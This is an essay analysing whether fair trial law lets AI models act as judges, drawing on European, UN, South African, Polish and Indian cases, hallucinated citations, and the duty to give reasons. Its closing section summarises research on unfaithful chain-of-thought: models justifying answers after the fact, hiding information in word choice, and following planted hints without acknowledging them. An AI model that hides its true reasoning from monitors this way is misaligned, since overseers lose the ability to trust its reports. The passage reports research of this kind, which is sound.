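# What fair trial law implies about which decisions must stay with humans

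## What fair trial law guarantees and where it applies

Fair trial law governs how courts and similar bodies decide a person's guilt or legal rights. In Europe the main text is Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, a 1950 treaty that the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg enforces against the 46 member states of the Council of Europe. The nearest worldwide equivalent is Article 14 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 United Nations treaty. Both texts were written with human judges in mind because all judges at the time were human.

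AI has made that assumption worth examining. Suppose that a model (an AI system that produces text, scores or decisions, now usually a large language model) decided cases at least as well as judges do. Would the law still require a human, and for which tasks? Courts have to read the file, hear the witnesses, decide the case, explain the decision and, if the loser appeals, review it. The law might require a person for some of these tasks and allow software to do others.

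### The treaty texts

Anyone who faces a criminal charge, or a decision on their civil rights and obligations, has a right under Article 6 § 1 to "a fair and public hearing within a reasonable time by an independent and ...". The tribunal must pronounce its judgment publicly, but it may exclude the press and public from the hearing for reasons such as national security or the protection of children. The rest of the article adds protections for criminal defendants, including the presumption of innocence and adequate time and facilities to prepare a defence.

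Much of what lawyers mean by a fair trial is missing from the text of Article 6. The European Court of Human Rights has read it into the text case by case. In *Golder v. the United Kingdom* (1975), the Court held that the article includes a right to bring a civil claim before a court, and it has since derived a duty to give reasons, which the text doesn't mention. The *Guide on Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2024), a digest by the Court's Registry (its permanent legal staff) that does not bind the judges, sorts these requirements into institutional ones (what kind of body decides) and procedural ones (how that body treats the parties). The same distinction applies to models, because a model might run an impeccable procedure and still be the wrong kind of body to decide, or the reverse.

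A *tribunal* is a body set up by law that decides disputes or criminal charges under legal rules and can issue a binding decision. It can have any name, and the Court has accepted a Greek forestry disputes committee and the Court of Arbitration for Sport as tribunals. However, no minister or other non-judicial authority may have the power to alter its decisions to a party's disadvantage. *Impartiality* is both subjective, meaning that the decision-maker has no actual personal bias, and objective, meaning that no facts would give an outside observer legitimate doubt about the decision-maker's impartiality. A *reasoned decision* states its grounds well enough for the parties to understand and challenge it. *Immediacy*, which the Court applies in criminal cases, is the principle that whoever decides should have heard the evidence directly.

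Article 14 of the Covenant is similar, with some additions. Its authoritative interpretation is *General Comment No. 32* (2007) by the UN Human Rights Committee, the independent experts who monitor compliance with the treaty. The article first guarantees equality before courts, which applies whenever a state gives a judicial body a judicial task. It then guarantees a fair and public hearing before a tribunal that must be "competent" as well as independent and impartial. The remaining paragraphs deal with criminal justice, including compensation for miscarriages of justice and a bar on trying anyone twice for the same offence. The Committee regards the competence, independence and impartiality of the tribunal as an absolute right, so a government could hardly use cost or a backlog of cases to justify a tribunal that lacked them.

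The two articles differ on appeals. Article 14 § 5 gives anyone convicted of a crime the right to have a higher tribunal review the conviction and sentence. Article 6 does not require states to set up appeal courts, but any they do set up must be fair.

Other treaties and most constitutions contain a version of the same guarantee. The Council of Europe lists Articles 10 and 11 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, Article 47 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, Article 8 of the American Convention on Human Rights and Article 7 of the African Charter. In South Africa, section 34 of the Constitution guarantees a fair public hearing before a court or another independent and impartial tribunal, and section 35(3) sets out the rights of the accused. Canada protects the right in sections 7 and 11(d) of its Charter of Rights and Freedoms. The United States protects it through the due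 process clauses of the Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments and the Sixth Amendment's rights for criminal defendants. India's Constitution has no express fair trial clause, but its Supreme Court derives the right from Article 21, which protects life and personal liberty.

### Which decisions the guarantee covers

Fair trial guarantees do not apply to every decision that affects somebody. Of the two categories they cover, criminal charges are the easier to identify. A state cannot avoid these guarantees by relabelling a punishment, because the UN Human Rights Committee looks at a sanction's purpose, character and severity, whatever domestic law calls it.

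"Civil rights and obligations" is harder to define. The European Court of Human Rights requires a genuine and serious dispute over a right that domestic law at least arguably recognises, and the result of the proceedings must be directly decisive for that right. In *Athanassoglou and Others v. Switzerland* (2000), people who challenged the extension of a nuclear power station's licence failed on the last point because they had not shown that they personally faced an imminent danger. The Court found the link between the licence and their rights "too tenuous and remote".

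The Court has applied that test broadly. Article 6 now covers disputes over social security, welfare assistance and emergency housing, disciplinary cases in which a doctor or lawyer could lose the right to practise, and the placement of prisoners in high-security units. In *Pocius v. Lithuania* (2010), the Court applied it to a man's attempt to remove his name from a police database of people the authorities considered potentially dangerous, because the entry affected his reputation and job prospects. A scoring model could easily compile such a database.

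The civil limb excludes ordinary tax assessments, asylum, deportation and visa decisions, and political rights such as standing for election. These exclusions also matter for automation, because governments make tax and immigration decisions in enormous numbers and so are tempted to automate them. Article 6 would not prevent a state from handing its visa decisions to a model, though other law might. The Covenant is slightly wider. Its right to a tribunal does not cover deportation either, but if a state chooses to send deportation cases to a judicial body, the UN Human Rights Committee holds that body to impartiality, fairness and equality between the parties.

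Whether Article 6 applies also depends on timing, because an application for a benefit is not yet a dispute. In *Oji*, a January 2026 case about a state compensation scheme, the English Court of Appeal indicated that claims could involve civil rights once a genuine dispute arose, for instance when a claimant contested the amount at a review stage. This remark was not part of the binding ruling, according to a summary by the legal database Casemine. If the remark is right, a model could process first applications in bulk, and Article 6 would not apply until someone objected to the outcome.

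Even after somebody objects, an administrative authority or professional body that falls short of Article 6 may decide first, provided that a court with *full jurisdiction* can then review the case. Such a court can re-examine the questions of fact and law that matter and overturn the decision. The Committee likewise requires a tribunal to determine the matter at one stage at least. The review must be genuine, and in *Tinnelly & Sons and McElduff v. the United Kingdom* (1998) the Court found a violation where the authorities had already decided the essential question and their decision bound the courts. Review by a court that treated a model's score as beyond question would seem to fall short in the same way. The Committee does not allow another body to decide first in the case of criminal convictions, which breach the Covenant if made by a body that is not a tribunal.

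Most private decisions are even further from what Article 6 covers. An employer who dismisses someone is not holding a trial, and neither is a platform that deletes a post or an AI company that decides whether to release a system or shut down a misbehaving agent. Article 6 applies if the dispute reaches a court, as it did in *Buchholz v. Germany* (1981), where a private firm had dismissed an employee. Sports arbitration is a partial exception, because the Court has applied the article's standards to arbitral bodies that athletes could not avoid. Article 6 therefore does not require a company to include a human reviewer in its procedure for overseeing its AI systems. Anyone who wants one can still argue by analogy, but the strength of that argument depends on the reasons behind each requirement.

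### A guarantee about procedure

Article 6 guarantees procedural fairness, which in practice means that the court hears both parties and puts them on an equal footing. The Registry remarks that people often misunderstand the word "fair", which is naturally read as meaning that the side in the right should win. The European Court of Human Rights refuses to act as a "fourth instance", meaning another appeal court above the national ones. It leaves national courts' errors of fact and law alone unless their findings are "arbitrary or manifestly unreasonable", which it very rarely concludes. One exception is *Dulaurans v. France* (2000), where the error was so evident that no reasonable court could have made it. The UN Human Rights Committee takes the same position, and its general comment states that Article 14 does not ensure "the absence of error".

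Whether a trial was fair therefore does not depend on whether its result was correct. Under *García Ruiz v. Spain* (1999), a losing party who could present their evidence, contest the other side's, and read a proper explanation of why they lost has no valid complaint to the European Court of Human Rights merely because the national court was mistaken. In *Xavier Lucas v. France* (2022), the French courts rejected an application because the lawyer had filed it on paper, although the compulsory online form had no suitable option for it. The Court found a violation without deciding whether the application deserved to succeed.

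*Decision quality* means how accurate, consistent and lawful decisions are, whoever makes them. Proof that a model beats judges on decision quality would do little to settle whether Article 6 allows a model to judge cases, because the article does not give the power to judge to whoever makes the fewest mistakes. Proof that a model is sometimes wrong would not alone show that a trial before it would be unfair, because human judges also make errors, and those errors rarely breach the Convention.

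*Legitimacy* is the right to make a decision that binds others. *Perceived legitimacy* is people's belief that the decider has that right. A stranger who knew the correct sentence for a burglar would still have no right to impose it. Philosophers disagree about whether a highly accurate model would also lack that right.

### Deciding, advising and reviewing

The *final decision maker* is the person or system whose decision takes effect unless someone else reopens it. An adviser supplies material for that decision, such as a clerk's memo or a risk-assessment tool's score. A reviewer re-examines an existing decision and can set it aside. Article 6 applies to whoever determines the case, at first instance or on review, but advice can fall almost entirely outside it. In *Fayed v. the United Kingdom* (1994), Article 6 did not apply to an official investigation meant to establish facts on which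 other authorities might later act, even though the resulting report may damage the reputations of the people it names.

A model that only flags cases or summarises files is like the investigators in *Fayed* only while somebody else really decides. People tend to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, which is known as *automation bias*, and if an official approves every recommendation, the model is in effect making the decisions. Data protection law has a related category, the *solely automated decision*, which has legal or similarly significant effects and is made without meaningful human involvement.

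For this reason, whether a human should be in charge needs to be asked separately for each *oversight function*, meaning each distinct task in checking or controlling decisions. Flagging, summarising, deciding, giving reasons, reviewing and sanctioning are all separate functions, and the case for a human may be strong for one and weak for another.

### No ruling yet on a machine judge

As of early December 2026, no international court appears to have ruled on whether an AI model can be a tribunal. The Registry of the European Court of Human Rights keeps a running list of notable civil cases, *Article 6 Civil*. None of its fifty latest entries, which run from July 2024 to 29 October 2026, describes a dispute about an AI decision maker. This is good evidence about the Court's civil cases but weaker evidence about everything else, because the list is selective and leaves out criminal trials.

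The Registry of the European Court of Human Rights also gathered the Court's technology cases for a judicial seminar, in *Protecting human rights in a world of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). It said it did not intend to predict how the judges would decide a case about AI. Human judges decided every Article 6 case in the collection. The most relevant is probably *Sigurður Einarsson and Others v. Iceland* (2019), in which prosecutors had used search software to select documents from a mass of bank data. The Court accepted this in principle and found no violation on that point, but thought the defence should have a chance to help set the criteria for relevance.

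For now, any answer about models has to be inferred from rulings on human judges, and the inference is open to dispute. Margaret Satterthwaite, as UN Special Rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, argues in her non-binding report *Artificial intelligence in judicial systems* (2025) that the right to an independent and impartial tribunal already requires access to a human judge.

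## Whether a tribunal must consist of human beings

Satterthwaite gives little argument for her position. Her report first states it in a single sentence, after a summary of the treaty law, without giving a reason. Later she adds the views of judges she consulted, who agreed that AI must never replace a human in making final decisions. Some thought that family cases need human understanding, others that only a human verdict respects a defendant's dignity, and others that AI cannot reason and so cannot give a reasoned decision. These are reasons for wanting a human judge, but none is an interpretation of the word "tribunal". The last is also a claim about technology that may soon be false, if it isn't already.

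Her position is still demanding, because it makes a human judge part of a right that the UN Human Rights Committee regards as absolute. She argues that even small claims should not be exempt, since the people who bring them may depend heavily on the money. A rule this strict needs a firmer basis, and some lawyers look for one in what a tribunal is.

### The argument from the word "tribunal"

Neither Article 6 nor Article 14 states that a judge must be human. Farooqui, who teaches law at the University of Sharjah, argues in *Prawo do bycia sądzonym przez człowieka* ("The right to be judged by a human", 2026) that the drafters assumed this requirement and did not spell it out. The article, published in English in a Polish law journal, concludes that both treaties already contain an implicit right to a human judge.

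The same assumption appears in more detail in national constitutions. Zaradkiewicz (2026), a judge of Poland's Supreme Court, examines the Polish constitution in *Robot Judge and the Right to a Fair Trial*. It entrusts judicial power to "judges", and Polish lawyers have always taken these to be natural persons with a law degree, judicial training and an unimpeachable character. It also lets ordinary citizens help decide cases as lay judges, who are natural persons as well. South Africa's wording is more explicit. The law firm Webber Wentzel, in *The right to a human judge* (2026), points to section 174(1) of the Constitution, under which any suitably qualified "woman or man" who is fit and proper may become a judicial officer.

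The rules surrounding judicial office also presuppose a person. States appoint judges, swear them in, pay them, protect them from dismissal and discipline them for misconduct. The German legal scholar Anna Bernzen, whom Zaradkiewicz quotes, remarks that an automatic system draws no salary and cannot retire, "but it can be switched off". The oath is perhaps the clearest example. South African judges swear to administer justice "without fear, favour or prejudice", and they can lose their reputation and position if they break that promise, whereas software that printed the same words would lose nothing by breaking it.

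These premises imply that a machine cannot be a tribunal, however well it decides, because nobody can appoint it to judicial office or hold it to an oath, and a body without judges in office is not a court.

### What "established by law" adds

Article 6 requires a tribunal "established by law". In the leading case on that phrase, *Guðmundur Andri Ástráðsson v. Iceland* (2020), the European Court of Human Rights found a violation because of how one of the judges in a criminal appeal had been appointed. Ástráðsson had appealed against a conviction for road traffic offences to Iceland's new Court of Appeal, which had fifteen judges. An expert committee had assessed the candidates, but the Minister of Justice replaced four of its top fifteen with people it had ranked lower, without evaluating them independently or giving adequate reasons. Parliament then approved the whole list in one vote, although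 the law required a separate vote on each candidate. One of the Minister's four choices later sat on Ástráðsson's appeal. Iceland's Supreme Court acknowledged the breaches but let the conviction stand.

The judge's presence on the bench deprived Ástráðsson of a lawful tribunal because of how she had been appointed, even though nobody disputed her competence. The expert committee had found her qualified, and the government pointed out that she had 32 years of judicial experience. Similarly, a model's record of excellent decisions would not make up for a defective appointment.

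The Court explained that the phrase covers a court's legal basis, its compliance with the rules that govern it, and the composition of the bench in each case. Its purpose is to ensure that laws passed by parliament, rather than the government's discretion, determine how the courts are organised. Even a human who works for the court needs legal authority to act as a tribunal. In *Ezgeta v. Croatia* (2017), the problem was that a court administrator had conducted proceedings without authority under domestic law. A judge who quietly let a model decide a case today would face the same problem, because no law has given the model that power. However, according to ECHRCaseLaw's *Participation of a judge illegally appointed by the Minister of Justice*, a summary of the Icelandic case, the Court did not want every irregularity in an appointment to count as a violation.

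Another passage in the judgment seems to describe what sort of being a judge is. The Court held that the notion of a tribunal inherently includes judges being selected on merit, meaning people with the necessary "technical competence and moral integrity". The higher the court, the more demanding the selection should be, though different criteria may apply to lay judges. Merit selection also supports public confidence and helps secure each judge's personal independence.

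A state could test a model's technical competence much as it tests candidates for judgeships. Moral integrity is harder to assess. In ordinary speech, a person has integrity if they could have given in to temptation and did not. A government defending a machine court would reply that integrity matters because it prevents corrupt decisions, and Zaradkiewicz concedes that AI would be difficult to bribe with money. The European Court of Human Rights did not have to choose between these readings because it was considering how states pick judges from human candidates. The passage is therefore weak evidence that the Court meant to exclude non-human judges.

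### *FJL v TGO*

A judge addressed the question directly in July 2026 in the High Court of South Africa's *FJL v TGO*, a case that began as a dispute over school fees. A divorced father wanted to move his two children from a private school to a public one. An acting judge, who holds office temporarily, refused and ordered that they stay. In March 2026 the acting judge also ruled that this order should take effect while the father pursued an appeal, and the father challenged that ruling before three judges in Johannesburg.

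Shortly before the hearing, the father's lawyers filed a list of faulty citations in the March judgment. Some gave a real case the reference of an unrelated decision. Others garbled the quotations. A passage attributed to a 2012 case included a sentence from a judgment of November 2025. Five paragraphs cited "Lubbe v Volkswagon SA", a case that does not exist. The mother's lawyers agreed that the list was accurate, and a senior law librarian and a court researcher confirmed it. The acting judge had attributed some of the references to the mother's junior counsel, but the father's lawyers accepted that she had not supplied the faulty ones.

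All three judges dismissed the father's appeal. Judge Wright, joined by Judge Mahosi, thought the ruling was correct and declined to discuss AI. Judge Opperman wrote in a separate concurring judgment that the most plausible explanation for the Lubbe case was that an AI tool had invented it. But Opperman made no finding that the acting judge had used AI, because the acting judge had not yet had an opportunity to answer.

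If AI had produced the reasoning and "the true decision maker was a machine", Opperman would have held without hesitation that this infringed the father's right to a fair hearing under section 34 of the Constitution. Opperman reasoned that handing the decision to "a robot" breaches the oath of office that acting judges take and denies the party a hearing by a court within the meaning of section 34.

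No later court has to follow this statement, because it appears in a concurrence that neither of the other judges joined and concerns facts that Opperman did not find. Webber Wentzel believes this is the first time a South African judge has said that adjudication by machine would be unconstitutional, and expects the statement to be persuasive. Litigants would in any case struggle to prove that a judge had relied on AI.

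The mother kept her order despite the faulty citations. Opperman redid the legal analysis with genuine authorities, reached the same conclusion, and sent the judgment to the Legal Practice Council, which regulates South African lawyers, so that it could investigate the acting judge. India's Supreme Court had taken a much stricter approach four weeks earlier, ruling that courts must set aside decisions that rest on invented precedents.

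Opperman's point about the oath is a good argument against secret delegation. An acting judge who promises to administer justice according to law, and then lets a chatbot do it, has broken the promise. The argument is weaker against a machine that parliament has openly appointed, because no human judge has delegated anything. The right to a hearing by a court would still matter, but section 34 also permits "another independent and impartial tribunal or forum" where appropriate. The words "woman or man" apply to judicial officers, and such a forum could arguably operate without a judicial officer.

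The court in Opperman also found no reported case from the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia or the United States in which a judge had expressly delegated the outcome to generative AI. It added that judicial guidance in those countries strongly suggests that litigants are entitled to human adjudication. But that guidance covers how existing judges and court users should handle AI tools and does not address whether a legislature could set up a different kind of court.

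### Whether a legislature could appoint a machine

The drafters' assumption that judges would be human is weak support for a permanent rule, because they did not consider machine judges and reject them. They presumably also assumed that litigants would file on paper, and nobody infers from this that electronic filing breaches Article 6. The identity of the judge does seem central to a trial in a way that the method of filing is not, but the case for a human judge then depends on what a human contributes, which we cannot learn from the drafters' silence.

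Since *Tyrer v. the United Kingdom* (1978), the European Court of Human Rights has read the Convention in the light of present-day conditions. This approach could support or weaken a requirement that judges be human. In the Icelandic case, the Court surveyed forty states and gave weight to its finding that nineteen of them clearly treated a judge's initial appointment as part of "established by law". A similar survey about machine judges today would probably favour human judges. Farooqui finds that Europe, the United States and China all want AI to assist judges without replacing them, though for different reasons. Recital 61 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act states that final decision-making "must remain a human-driven activity".

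Farooqui's reading that the Act prohibits fully automated adjudication is too strong. Recitals explain a law's purpose and help courts interpret it, but they don't create prohibitions alone. Under the Act's binding provisions, AI that helps courts apply the law counts as high-risk, and, as Farooqui notes, such systems are lawful if they meet strict conditions. A right that rests on agreement among governments could also weaken if governments changed their minds.

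Lydia Wolff goes further in a 2022 book that Zaradkiewicz discusses at length. She argues that Germany's Basic Law shows only that a human judge is compatible with the constitution, not that a machine judge is incompatible with it. On her reading, introducing a machine judge might take many changes to ordinary legislation but no constitutional amendment. Zaradkiewicz admits that Poland's constitution could be read similarly, since it does not expressly require judges to be human. But he thinks a machine judge would require an amendment or at least a new understanding of the text, and he considers both unlikely.

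A parliament could pass a statute making one tested version of a model the court for a defined class of claims, fixing its term, and forbidding ministers to alter it or switch it off during that term. Wolff suggests something close to this when she argues that only the legislature should decide whether to activate or remove a judicial algorithm. Such a statute would meet much of the concern about government discretion that decided the Icelandic case. It would also cure the defect in *Ezgeta*, since the machine would have legal authority. The European Court of Human Rights has said that "established by law" does not require states to adopt uniform appointment practices.

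Personal responsibility is harder to reproduce by statute. An oath and a disciplinary code apply to the person who decided the case. Parliament could make the developer or the court's president answerable for a model's errors, but they would be answering for decisions they had not made. It is unsettled whether fair trial law forbids separating responsibility from decision-making in this way.

South Africa's use of acting judges suggests that fair trial law tolerates some looseness in how judges can be removed. Opperman observed that the constitutional removal procedure does not cover acting judges, and that the usual response to a bad one is not to renew the appointment. The Constitutional Court accepted acting judges in 1996 because of three safeguards: the oath, the constitutional protection of judicial independence, and the Minister's lack of control over which cases they hear. A statute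 could give a machine the last two safeguards but could not straightforwardly replicate the oath.

Another objection is democratic. Judges exercise public power, and Zaradkiewicz argues that their authority must trace back to the people, at least indirectly through the elected bodies that appoint them. He finds it difficult to imagine a machine with such a mandate, though he allows that it is theoretically possible. It is not obvious why a machine that an elected parliament chose by statute would have a weaker mandate than a judge whom a minister selected. Wolff worries that an algorithm with judicial power would have an unlimited say over how society's values apply, so she wants independent humans to decide complex questions of value case by case. Her objection to concentrating judicial power is serious, but it doesn't depend on what the word "tribunal" means.

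Zaradkiewicz ultimately disqualifies machines because of what they cannot do, not because they lack a human body. Human judges can analyse information, reason logically and check how they reached a decision, and he thinks that machines cannot do this adequately at the current stage of development. His argument will no longer hold once machines can. Farooqui tries to avoid this problem by considering AI that reasons as well as people do, and concludes that human review would then be largely symbolic but still worth keeping for trust and accountability. A symbolic safeguard is hard to reconcile with the Strasbourg court's insistence that Convention rights be "practical and effective".

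More limited uses of machines avoid most of this dispute. Germany's code of civil procedure already permits automated processing of payment orders, which creditors use to collect debts. Zaradkiewicz would let a machine make this kind of preliminary decision if a party could then ask a judge to review it. He also wonders whether machine courts might one day work like arbitration, open only to parties who consent. Someone who believes a tribunal must be human could accept both ideas, because each leaves a human court available to anyone who wants one.

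### A new right or an old one

Some scholars are campaigning for a new right to a human decision, which would be puzzling if fair trial law already guaranteed a human judge. The best-known advocate is Yuval Shany, a law professor at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. In *The Case for a New Right to a Human Decision* (2023), he tests the proposed right against the justifications given for earlier additions to human rights law. In a companion essay, *From digital rights to international human rights* (2023), he writes that the right is hard to connect to any existing one, including due process, so recognising it would mean creating a "brand new human right".

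He traces the idea to a 1978 French law that banned basing certain decisions about human conduct solely on automated profiling. Versions of the idea now appear in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), China's 2021 law on personal information and an African Union convention that entered into force in 2023. In his account, successful new rights have had moral arguments, a cost-benefit analysis of the problem, and broad political support. He found that advocates of a right to a human decision rarely claimed such support, but he expected that to change.

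Governments have since given him some reason for confidence. *The right to human decision* (2026) lists the African Union, Canada, China, the EU, the United Arab Emirates, the United States and Uruguay among those that endorse such a right. But the paper describes these endorsements as part of AI ethics guidelines, which are much weaker evidence of a human right than treaty obligations are.

The two rights differ in scope, which explains much of the puzzle. Shany's proposal covers automated decisions generally, including a bank's refusal of a loan, which Article 6 would not reach unless the dispute came before a court. One can therefore consistently believe that courts already need human judges and that banks need a new rule. Some disagreement with Satterthwaite remains, however, because Shany describes due process as a poor fit for the right and counts AI that assists judges among the uses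 that cause particular concern.

Farooqui wants new law for a different reason, which is to make an implicit right explicit. He suggests an additional protocol to the European Convention, a general comment from the UN Human Rights Committee, or amendments to national constitutions. In a general comment, the Committee interprets Article 14 as it stands, so it could properly adopt one only if it thought the right was already there. A protocol would bind only the states that ratified it, and a state that stayed out might argue that it had never agreed to a human judge. The campaign for new law suggests that its supporters would rather not rely on the word "tribunal" alone, but it isn't an admission that the right is missing, because legislators often write down what courts have already implied.

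The strength of the right also depends on its source. The GDPR makes exceptions for contracts, national legislation and consent, and Shany notes that the laws he surveyed range from outright bans to opt-outs and rights of appeal. Under those laws a person may have to accept a machine's decision first and ask for a human afterwards. Satterthwaite's version of the right has no exceptions, because she places it inside an absolute guarantee. A legislature would find it much easier to remove human judges if the right to one rested on data protection law.

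## What reasons are for and whether a model can give them

A current model can set out the facts of a case, answer both sides and apply the law in readable prose. Some of Satterthwaite's judges think AI cannot give a reasoned decision, but that view is already out of date if it means AI cannot produce text that reads like one. Whether that text counts as reasons in the legal sense depends on why the law requires reasons.

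### How much a court has to explain

In *Hadjianastassiou v. Greece* (1992), a military appeal court convicted an air force officer of disclosing secrets. He had five days to appeal, but the judgment read out in court omitted the grounds he needed to challenge. By the time he received the full record, he could no longer add to his appeal. The European Court of Human Rights found a violation because national courts must state the grounds for their decisions clearly enough.

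In *Van de Hurk v. the Netherlands* (1994), the Court held that judges need not reply in detail to every argument. It set a limit on that freedom later the same year in *Ruiz Torija v. Spain*. A landlord wanted to end the lease of a bar because the tenant had installed gaming machines, and the tenant objected, among other things, that the landlord had sued too late. The appeal court ruled for the landlord without mentioning the time limit. The Court found a violation because the objection could have ended the case and nobody could tell whether the appeal court had rejected it or overlooked it. It added that the extent of the duty to give reasons varies with the nature of the decision and the circumstances of the case.

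The modern formula comes from *Moreira Ferreira v. Portugal (no. 2)* (2017), in which the European Court of Human Rights held that parties can expect a "specific and explicit reply" to the arguments that decide the outcome. Portugal's Supreme Court had given one when it refused to reopen a conviction, so there was no violation. Where a case concerns interference with a Convention right, the Court also checks whether the reasons were automatic or stereotyped. The Court applied a related test in *Yüksel Yalçınkaya v. Türkiye* (2023) and ruled against Turkey. Turkish courts had convicted a man of belonging to a terrorist organisation, mainly because he had used an encrypted messaging app. They did not address vital points about that evidence, which gave him good reason to fear that they had heard his case only "as a matter of form".

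A model could easily meet much of this standard, since it can list every argument in a file and quickly reply to each. Stereotyped reasons are a more realistic danger, because software can reuse the same paragraphs in thousands of cases, changing only the names. But overworked judges use stock paragraphs too, and the Court's objection applies equally to theirs.

### Four functions of reasons

Reasons show the parties that the court heard them, which makes a loss easier to accept. Having to give reasons makes the judge find objective arguments for the result. Reasons also let the loser appeal properly, which the Greek officer could not do. They also inform the public, which the Court links to confidence in the courts and to preventing arbitrary power.

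A party has been heard only if their argument had some chance of changing the result. By replying courteously to each objection, even the minor points that *Van de Hurk* allows a judge to skip, a model could easily give the parties the impression that the court had heard them, even if it had settled on the outcome beforehand. A human judge can do the same, but with a model, a court could run the case again without the argument, or with a better version of it, and see whether the outcome changed.

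Writing out reasons can discipline a decision only while the decision is still open. American judges sometimes speak of an opinion that "won't write", meaning that a conclusion which seemed right at the hearing can't be justified in writing. A model that writes out its reasoning before it answers might benefit in a similar way, because the words it has already produced influence the words that follow. An explanation requested after the model has given its verdict can't have this effect, however good it is. A legislature that wanted this discipline would therefore have to regulate the order in which a model works, as well as the document it produces.

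Appeals require less of whoever writes the reasons, because an appeal lawyer can spot a repealed statute, an unanswered argument or a misread contract whether a person or a model wrote the text. Reasons are no use to the appellant when they omit the real ground for the decision. For example, someone who lost because of their surname cannot appeal on that ground if the judgment discusses only the limitation period.

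Public reasons also let people who were not in court work out how the same court would treat them. A model's published reasons would serve this purpose if people could reliably predict its next decision from them, and researchers have measured directly whether they can.

### Juries, which give no reasons

Human decision-makers do not always have to give reasons. In nearly all European countries with a traditional jury, jurors deliberate in private and return a verdict without reasons. *Taxquet v. Belgium* (2010) is the leading case on whether this is fair.

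Richard Taxquet stood trial in Liège with seven co-defendants for the murder of an honorary minister and the attempted murder of the minister's partner. The trial lasted more than two months. The presiding judge put thirty-two questions to the jury, only four of which concerned Taxquet, and the jury answered yes to all four. Under Belgian law, he had no right to an ordinary appeal.

In 2009 a chamber of the European Court of Human Rights found a violation and thought it essential to explain precisely why the jury had answered each question as it did. This alarmed governments that use juries. Ireland asked how a system that had operated for centuries before the Convention could now breach it. The following year the Grand Chamber, which rehears the most important cases, also ruled for Taxquet but on narrower grounds. It held that Article 6 does not require jurors to give reasons, but that the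 accused and the public must be able to understand the verdict. A state can ensure this through the judge's directions to the jury, precise questions or an appeal.

Taxquet had none of these in adequate form. The four questions about him used the same wording as those about his co-defendants and mentioned no specific circumstances. He could not tell which evidence had convinced the jury or how it saw his role compared with the others'. The Court contrasted his trial with that of Maurice Papon in France, where the jury had answered 768 questions that were precise enough to make up for the missing reasons.

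ECHR Blog (2011) pointed to a law review article according to which the ruling was orthodox on its face but contained remarks that might threaten unreasoned verdicts. That has not happened. In *Lhermitte v. Belgium* (2016), the European Court of Human Rights considered the case of a mother whom a Belgian jury had convicted of murdering her five children, again without giving reasons. The Grand Chamber held that the other safeguards were adequate and found no violation.

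These cases support the argument for a machine court in one respect. If a jury may convict a man of murder without explaining its reasoning, then Article 6 cannot require access to the decider's actual thinking. It requires that the accused can understand the result. Taxquet would have learned far more from a model's findings on each piece of evidence against each defendant than he did from the jury.

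But the Court excuses jurors from giving reasons partly because of who they are. It described the jury as the product of a "legitimate desire to involve citizens in the administration of justice", and Belgium had argued that the jury's composition was the main safeguard against arbitrary decisions. A model is not a group of citizens, so the exemption is unlikely to cover it. A court would probably hold it to the standard for professional judges, whose decisions people understand mainly through the reasons they give.

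Judge Jebens, who agreed with the result in *Taxquet*, questioned whether professional judges' explanations of jury verdicts truly reflected what the jurors thought. Norway's Supreme Court had required such explanations in exceptional cases after the 2009 ruling, although the judges had taken no part in the jury's deliberations. The same doubt applies to models, since an explanation can be clear and legally sound without giving the actual reason for the decision.

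### Invented precedents

Reasons can also contain defects that any reader with a law library can detect. The Supreme Court of India's *Pooja Ramesh Singh v. Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd* (2026) concerned an insolvency case against a company that had guaranteed another company's loans. The tribunal that admitted the case in August 2024 had relied on six judgments. Three of the citations did not exist. Two were correct, but the judgments did not contain the paragraphs the tribunal had quoted. The last was a real citation with the wrong case name, and the paragraph quoted from it did not exist.

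The bank swore that the citations came from the tribunal's own research and not from the bank's lawyers. The appeal tribunal then repeated the list of cases and upheld the order, so human review had already taken place without catching any of the errors.

On 2 July 2026 two Supreme Court judges set both decisions aside. They declared that a ruling that relies on even "an iota" of invented precedent is "no decision in the eyes of the law", whether the material affected the outcome directly or indirectly. They expressed no opinion on who should win and sent the case back to the tribunal, to decide within two weeks if possible.

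The Indian rule is stricter than an ordinary rule about legal error. The appeal tribunal had a separate and apparently genuine ground for its decision, a clause under which the guarantee survived any merger of the guarantor. The Supreme Court did not ask whether that clause alone was enough. Under the same rule, the ruling challenged in *FJL v TGO* would have been set aside too. The rule may force parties to repeat litigation that was always going to end the same way. But it also gives tribunals a strong incentive to check their reasons, because they cannot defend fabricated ones by pointing to a correct result.

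The two judges who decided *Pooja Ramesh Singh* had reason to be severe. They had already taken up a trial court order based on four fabricated cases. *Phantom Precedents*, on the blog Law and Other Things, reports that in March 2026 India's Supreme Court had described invented judgments as a problem of epidemic proportions. Stanford HAI's *Legal AI's Legibility Problem* (2026) counts more than 1,700 legal cases worldwide that involve hallucinated facts, cases or laws. In the same piece, Stanford law professor Daniel Ho says we know surprisingly little about how often legal AI systems go wrong, so we cannot work out their error rate from the count.

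The Supreme Court also wanted "a human in the loop at every stage" and warned that people who delegate their thinking may lose the capacity for it. But it voided the decisions on the ground that the precedents were false. That ground applies to a judge who makes up a case without AI, but not to a model that cites only real ones. The court noted that its judgment had no bearing on the "rightful use of AI". Checking whether a citation exists is also among the easier tasks to automate, so false citations are a poor basis for permanently requiring humans to write reasons.

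### Whether the stated reasons produced the answer

A more serious objection is that a model's reasons may be real law, correctly applied, and still have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. Researchers call stated reasoning *faithful* when it reflects the computation the model performed. Most research on faithfulness concerns the *chain of thought*, the step-by-step text that many models write before answering.

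*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes several ways a model's written reasoning can mislead. The model may have settled on its answer first and justified it afterwards. It may need the extra text to compute the answer, even though the words do not describe the computation. It may also encode information in its choice of words that an ordinary reader would miss. No single test detects all of these.

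The usual test for after-the-fact justification is to plant a hint. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave 498 multiple-choice questions to twelve openly available reasoning models. Each model answered first without a hint and then with one that pointed to a wrong answer. One hint, for example, attributed that answer to a Stanford professor, and another attributed it to the model itself in an earlier conversation. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases, and Young then checked whether the chain of thought acknowledged the hint.

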